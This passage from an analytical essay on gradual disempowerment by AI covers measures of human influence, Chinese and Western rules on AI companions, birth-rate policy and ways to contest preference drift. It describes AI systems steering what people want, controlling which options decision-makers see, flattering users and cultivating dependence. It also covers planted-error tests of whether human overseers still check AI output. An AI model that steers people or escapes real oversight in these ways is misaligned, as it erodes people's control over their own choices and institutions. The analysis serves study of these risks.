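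It is harder to decide who sets the baseline. Nobody can observe what people would have wanted without AI, so the designers would have to estimate it, ideally from a holdout group. A company might prefer to compare each new model with its last one. If each yearly model moved people one point further than the last, every model would pass easily, but people would have moved ten points after ten models. Kanwal and Tran warn that where people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, a baseline of no intervention would protect preferences that most people would want to change.

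Measuring the gap could widen it. Kanwal and Tran treat asking about preferences as a way of influencing them, since people often work out what they want only when asked. A woman asked about children every year may think about them more than she otherwise would. If researchers ask people with and without the AI feature the same questions equally often, much of this effect should cancel out. They could also compare a panel with new samples of people who had never answered the question.

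A limit on the size of a change would still treat welcome and unwelcome changes the same. Researchers could get better evidence by asking a panel of people in advance how they would feel about their preferences changing, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. They might ask whether people would mind coming to prefer a chatbot to a partner, and whether their answer would depend on how the chatbot brought this about. If people's preferences later changed, researchers would have a record of what they had thought about such a change beforehand.

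Researchers would also get better evidence by asking people again after they had lived with the results. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) tested a browser tool that asked users to rate important AI conversations at the time and reconsider them later. In a two-week trial with eight people, the two sets of answers differed. The trial shows that the method can work, but it was too small to show how often people change their minds.

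### Measuring influence directly

People can lose influence while their preferences stay the same, so surveys of what they want are not enough. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching quantities such as labour's share of income and the share of important decisions that AI makes. Here are some candidates:

| Indicator | Is anyone collecting it? | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Yes, every quarter in the United States | Public statistics offices |
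| Wanted and actual family size | Yes, though surveys of wanted size are less regular than birth records | Statistics offices and survey organisations, mostly public |
| Decisions delegated to AI | Not in any widely accepted form | The firms and agencies that delegate, and AI companies |
| How often people override AI, and how long they take to decide | Perhaps inside some organisations | Those organisations |
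| Willingness and ability to take a decision back | Not routinely | Mostly nobody, since it takes a test to find out |

The longest record is of labour's share of income, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines as the percentage of output that goes to workers. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that it fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It fell again in the third quarter, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

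The fall in workers' share of national income looks like what the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts, but most of it came too early for AI to explain. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economist Gregory Daco's view that the productivity gains so far also predate AI. The indicator could also miss a loss of influence, because workers might keep their share of income for years after managers had stopped making the important decisions.

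The gap between how many children people want and how many they have can shrink because people want fewer. Suppose people want 2.1 children on average and have 1.5. If AI lowers the number they want to 1.6 and the number they have to 1.3, the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A government that tracked only the gap would think its family policy was working. It needs to track and publish both figures separately.

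Delegated decisions are the most relevant to influence and the hardest to count. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) call a group decisive if its members can determine a decision's outcome by agreeing. They propose tracking the size and membership of the smallest decisive groups.

In a council of five that decides by majority, any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten possible groups of three that can decide. At first, all ten consist only of humans. The number of all-human groups falls to four when an AI system takes one seat, to one when AI systems hold two seats, and to zero when they hold three. The two remaining humans then can't decide anything without an AI system's vote. The largest drop comes with the first AI seat, when humans still hold four of the five seats.

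Counting seats could miss another mechanism Moon and Boudreaux describe, in which AI controls the agenda. Five humans might vote on every budget, but if an AI system chose which three budgets they saw, they would not know what it had left out. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI handles. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making.

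A low override rate could mean that the AI is usually right or that nobody is checking. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, suggests planting cases that a reviewer ought to flag. Suppose officials override 2% of an AI system's benefit decisions. If they catch 90 of 100 planted errors, they are probably still in charge, but if they catch only five, they are approving whatever they see. A commenter on the post added that such tests would mostly cover the failures people expect, and would miss officials who notice an error but have reasons not to act on it.

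Testing whether people could take a decision back would require a similar drill. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they still have the expertise and institutions to reverse a decision. The town could draw up one year's budget without AI and see how long it took. To measure whether people were willing to take decisions back, researchers could borrow the method from the Facebook study and ask people how much money they would need to do without an AI assistant for a month. If the price rose every year, people would be finding the assistant harder to give up. Researchers would need to ask them why, because the assistant might just have become more useful.

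Governments could start collecting many of these figures, but Mitchell and colleagues note that private companies own most long-term records of people's conversations with AI. Sharma and colleagues could look for a trend over a year only because they had access to Claude users' ratings. Some users donate their conversations to researchers, but these users may not be typical. Wider access would put privacy at risk, and records detailed enough to show which conversations change what people want would be equally useful to someone trying to change it.

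## How could such drift be contested?

People might resist a loss of influence long before any survey proved it was happening. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks theories of gradual disempowerment overlook this. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and argues that both describe only feedback that makes the danger worse. For example, companies that profit from AI gain political influence and use it to clear the way for more AI. In his view, both papers leave out negative feedback, in which a growing problem provokes a growing reaction against it.

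Organised protest is the most obvious way to contest such drift. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, and a few opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage training data. Jedlička expects more protest because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were.

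He also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. For the loss of influence to be global and permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, all of these approaches would have to fail.

In individuals, Jedlička points to reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. Someone whose AI system supervises them like a parent may rebel against it. But the same closeness can produce attachment, so he imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". The conflict could start before AI is powerful enough to justify it, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. He calls an upheaval caused by people's expectations of AI a "social singularity".

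Jedlička does not claim to predict any of this. He accepts that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues also consider resistance, arguing that people might try to protect their economic power through the state, but that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. The two accounts differ mainly on how strong the resistance would be.

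Weak resistance might only limit the damage. Suppose AI moves a population's preferences by one point a year, and public reaction undoes a fixed share of the accumulated change every year. The change stops growing when

total change = yearly drift ÷ share undone.

The total levels off at 5 points if the reaction undoes 20% of it a year, and at 20 points if the reaction undoes only 5%. If people come to like the change, the share undone falls and the total keeps rising.

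### Would people protest against a change they like?

The protests so far mostly concern losses people can see. The writers knew which jobs they were defending, and in 2023 they won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Reactance likewise depends on people feeling that they are losing a freedom they value, and the couple with the quiet evenings do not feel that.

People may even protest on behalf of AI. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies closed popular AI companion services to comply with new rules. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when she lost him. Some users deleted the apps in protest, and others urged people to call the authorities and complain. This was reactance, but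 in defense of the freedom to have an AI companion.

Low fertility is a harder test of Jedlička's argument, because it has been visible for decades and many governments have tried to reverse it. In most countries, this negative feedback was too weak. His critique gives good reason to doubt that lost jobs would lead smoothly to disempowerment, but much less reason to expect people to resist a change in their own tastes.

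### Did China restrict AI companions to raise births?

In April 2026, five Chinese government agencies issued rules for services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not flatter users excessively, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. They also must not manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or design a service to replace social interaction.

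Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives. Adults may, but the provider must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to keep the conversation going.

Many reports have linked the rules to China's falling birth rate. The full text, translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), does not mention births or marriage. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), carried on a Chinese government website, doesn't mention them either. It lists the rules' aims as healthy development of the industry, national security, the public interest and users' rights.

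The link between the rules and China's birth rate seems to come from analysts, journalists and the public. *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (2026) traces it to The Wall Street Journal, where Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said officials disliked the idea of chatbots taking people "out of the marriage market". Yet *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026), an earlier analysis of the draft rules, attributed them to concern about addiction and self-harm. ABC News reports that many Chinese people suspect the birth rate is a motive.

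The suspicion is plausible, since the government does want more births. But if births were its main concern, it probably would not have limited its ban on virtual partners to minors. The rules also encourage AI companionship for elderly people.

Companies must submit a safety assessment before launching a companion service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone is harmed. The power to close a service matters far more, and may explain why ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companions that adults could legally have kept.

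The rules do not cover work assistants, educational services or anything else without continuing emotional interaction. An AI system that slowly changed people's values through everyday advice could therefore fall outside them. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for their loose definitions and for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They would also consider users' mental state.

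The government also dropped one of the draft's more useful limits. The draft required companies to get each user's consent before training a model on their conversations, but the final rules require separate consent only for sensitive personal information. Companies are therefore free to train on much of the feedback that can reward flattery.

In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026) wants the government to support people who seek comfort from chatbots. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer quoted by ABC News, said AI kept her company when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and had no friends her own age there, and taking the chatbot away would not have changed that lack of friends.

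### What Western laws and companies forbid

European and American rules also concentrate on deception, dependence and immediate harm.

| Law | What it forbids or requires | How authorities or users enforce it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair informed decisions, change what people decide, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Regulators can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Open influence, and changes that people are happy with |
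| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots must not pass for human, must refer suicidal users to help, and must remind minors to take a break every three hours | Injured users can sue | Attachment that a company cultivates in adults |
| New York's companion law | Companions must remind users that they are not human and refer suicidal users to help | The state attorney general can seek penalties | The same |

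The European ban, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to covering preference drift. It applies to effects as well as intentions, and its preamble states that harm can accumulate over time. But a regulator would still have to show that a technique impaired people's judgement and led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. There may be no such decision if someone's preferences shift slightly in each of ten thousand pleasant conversations. Martin, who gave up dating for his companion, might have a case if its maker had secretly trained it to discourage him from dating, but he would first have to believe he had been harmed.

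An early version of the California bill would have stopped companion chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that provision, which would have limited how companies make people want to use chatbots. Singer and Sheehan contrast California's reliance on lawsuits with China's central oversight and note that nobody has tested either approach at scale. People sue only when they feel injured enough to do so, so lawsuits are more useful to a grieving parent than to a population whose views have changed.

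Some companies' own rules go further. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to flatter people or try to maximise engagement. It allows people to rely on Claude if they would endorse doing so on reflection. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own.

These rules address preference shaping more directly than the laws do, but the company that writes them also interprets them and can change them, and they do not bind its competitors. They are also hard to apply to gradual change. Claude went along with many of the users who left their moral judgements to it, and a user's reflection may also happen in conversation with Claude.

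### How much do governments pay for an extra birth?

If these rules fail, governments may try to reverse the change afterwards. Their efforts to raise birth rates suggest that this would be expensive.

South Korea's government spent about 280 trillion won on its low birth rate between 2006 and 2021, or roughly 43 million won (over $30,000) for every child born in those years. The fertility rate fell from 1.13 in 2006 to 0.72 in 2023, before rising again recently. The total overstates the help parents received, because much of the money went to housing programmes, and the rate might have fallen further without it. Even so, the policy did not come close to reversing the decline.

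Hungary at first looked more successful. Its government reportedly spends around 5% of national income on families, writes off some loans to couples who have three children, and exempts mothers of four from income tax for life. Fertility rose from about 1.25 children per woman in 2010 to 1.6 in 2021, then fell to about 1.4 by 2024. But in Czechia, which had no programme on that scale, it rose from about 1.5 to 1.8 over the same period and then also fell to about 1.4. Hungary's policies may have helped, but the comparison gives little reason to credit them with most of the rise.

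Better evidence comes from Quebec, which paid families up to 8,000 Canadian dollars per birth from 1988 to 1997, with the largest payments for third and later children. The economist Kevin Milligan compared Quebec with the rest of Canada and estimated that births rose by 12% among eligible families and by 25% among those who could get the full amount. Each additional birth cost about 15,000 Canadian dollars. A 2021 review by Janna Bergsvik and colleagues found that expanding childcare raised births fairly consistently, while the effects of cash payments were often temporary.

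Policy can raise births, but the gains are small compared with the decline. Even if a government achieved Quebec's best result for every family, a fertility rate of 0.8 would rise only to 1.0.

These policies change incentives and are not really attempts to change preferences. They might work well where a couple's only obstacle is the rent. But the payment needed rises as people's alternatives improve. The couple who valued a second child at 35 points had to give up 15 hours of leisure to have one. When an hour of leisure was worth 3 points, a government needed to offer them slightly more than 10 points to make the second child worthwhile. At 5 points an hour, it would have to offer more than 40. A payment that worked before AI made their leisure more valuable might have no effect afterwards.

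China's experience suggests that governments find it easier to lower births than to raise them. Its campaigns in the 1970s helped lower births. Since 2021 the government has allowed three children per couple and encouraged people to have them, but the birth rate reached a record low in 2025.

### What force achieved in Romania

In October 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned abortion for most women. Abortion had been the main method of birth control in Romania, with about four abortions for every live birth, and modern contraceptives were hard to get. The fertility rate nearly doubled in a year, from 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman.

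Then the fertility rate fell again, as people got illegal abortions or found other ways to avoid having children. By the early 1980s the rate was back to about 2, despite the ban. The government responded with stricter controls, including compulsory gynaecological examinations at workplaces. By 1989 more than 9,000 women had died from unsafe abortions, and Romania's orphanages held over 100,000 children. The new government lifted the ban that December, and by 1992 fertility was down to about 1.5.

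Force led to many births that would not otherwise have happened and did terrible harm, but there is no sign that it made Romanians want larger families. After 23 years, people had fewer children as soon as the law allowed it. A government that tried to reverse AI's effects on family life by force would probably have to keep coercing people for as long as it wanted the extra births.

### Keeping a part for people

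To protect human influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting how much AI systems can do or own without human oversight, and taxing AI revenue to support people and pay for human work in important sectors. They also propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that speak for people accurately. But they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

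The proposals differ in how well they would work if people's preferences changed. A tax can keep people comfortable after they have stopped making decisions, so by itself it mainly protects them against absolute disempowerment. A delegate that faithfully represents what its user now wants would also represent a wish to be left alone. Requiring people to take part in decisions is more robust, since it maintains their skills whether or not they enjoy using them. The requirement fails if officials approve whatever the AI system recommends, which the planted-error tests might reveal.

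Competition threatens all these limits. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and institutions that resist handing over tasks to AI to lose out eventually to those that don't. If a human-run office takes three weeks to issue a permit that an AI system could issue in a minute, builders may move to a town that uses the AI system. The limits would therefore be easier to keep in areas with little outside competition, such as juries and schools, or where countries agree to keep them.

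Protected spaces with little AI could help people keep habits that they cannot keep alone. Suppose all the pupils at a school are on their phones, and the school bans phones for a term. In Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model, at a phone price of 1.5, nearly all the pupils would keep meeting in person after the ban ended, because their friends would be there too. At a price of 1.4, they would drift back to their phones, and only a permanent ban would keep them off.

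Schools are a promising place to start creating AI-free spaces, since many already restrict phones, and children may be forming values that will last. Schools also reach children whose parents could not arrange an AI-free childhood for them. But a school that gave up AI tutors entirely might leave its pupils less able to get work, or less able to judge AI systems as adults. An AI-free afternoon would carry much less of this risk.

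### Is resistance just another way of shaping preferences?

Anyone who contests preference drift is also trying to influence what people want, and may be doing so more deliberately than the companies they criticise. A school that bans phones, for example, hopes its pupils will come to enjoy each other's company, and governments that pay for third children often hope to make large families normal again.

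If a government can decide which changes in taste are drift, it can use that label to oppose any change it dislikes, including women's wish for smaller families. China's rules illustrate this danger because they forbid companies to manipulate users but also require training data to conform to "socialist core values". The state is protecting people from companies' influence while strengthening its own.

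The objection shows that nobody can contest drift from a neutral position, but it doesn't make all methods equally bad. A rule that makes it easy to leave a chatbot gives people more control over their choices, whatever they then choose, while Romania's ban took a choice away. Providing information and childcare is closer to the chatbot rule, especially if the government publishes its aims and people can refuse the help.

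One way to check a policy is to ask whether its supporters would accept a result they didn't want. A government that offered good childcare would be protecting couples' choice if it accepted that most still wanted one child, but it would be pursuing a target if it kept increasing the pressure on childless people until births rose. The same check applies to policies meant to preserve people's influence. Supporters might have to accept that residents who ran their town's budget for a year then voted to return it to the AI system, but those residents would at least know what they were giving up.

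### What if people no longer want to resist?

People whose preferences have shifted may not want to contest the drift. They could reasonably resent rules that their earlier selves or their grandparents made to protect them from their own tastes.

One way to contest such drift is to act before it has gone far. The forum post *AI romantic partners will harm society if they go unregulated* argues for regulating AI romance early because it would be very hard to regulate once the industry was huge. The protests in China support this, since many opponents of the restrictions had already become attached to a companion. Before launch, companies could commit to letting outside researchers study holdout groups. Legislators could set limits on companions for children before a generation has grown up with them.

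People know least about a technology when it is new, so a strict early rule might prevent a harmless or even valuable change. It would also bind people's later selves, as Parfit's young Russian tried to bind his. Committing to a procedure avoids some of these problems. The young voters in the town could promise their successors a real opportunity to reconsider, without deciding for them what they should want.

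Scheduled reviews can give people a chance to reverse the drift even when many of them are indifferent. Suppose a town of 100 voters has handed control of its budget to an AI system, and any decision needs 51 votes. Thirty voters want to take the budget back, 30 want the AI system to keep it, and 40 don't care enough to vote, so neither side can win. If the transfer was permanent, the AI system keeps the budget. If the transfer expires every five years unless voters renew it, people take over again when it expires.

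The default therefore decides the outcome without changing anyone's preferences. This will annoy the 40 who don't care, particularly if the human budget is worse. And once 51 voters actively prefer the AI system, a review can only confirm it. Holding the vote after a year in which people had done the work would still help, because voters could then compare the alternatives from experience.

Communities that live differently can preserve other choices after a majority has stopped wanting them. Someone raised among AI companions might visit a place where few people use them and prefer life there. Jedlička's expectation that countries will diverge is encouraging, though the differences may be superficial if the same few models advise people everywhere. Communities that use less AI would also need affordable land, as the Amish do.

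Such communities should not be able to trap their members. A village that kept out AI by denying its children an education would limit their choices at least as much as a chatbot might. Young people need enough schooling and money to leave, and outsiders need a realistic way to join. Some of these communities would then lose too many of their children to survive, even if the people who stayed were happy.
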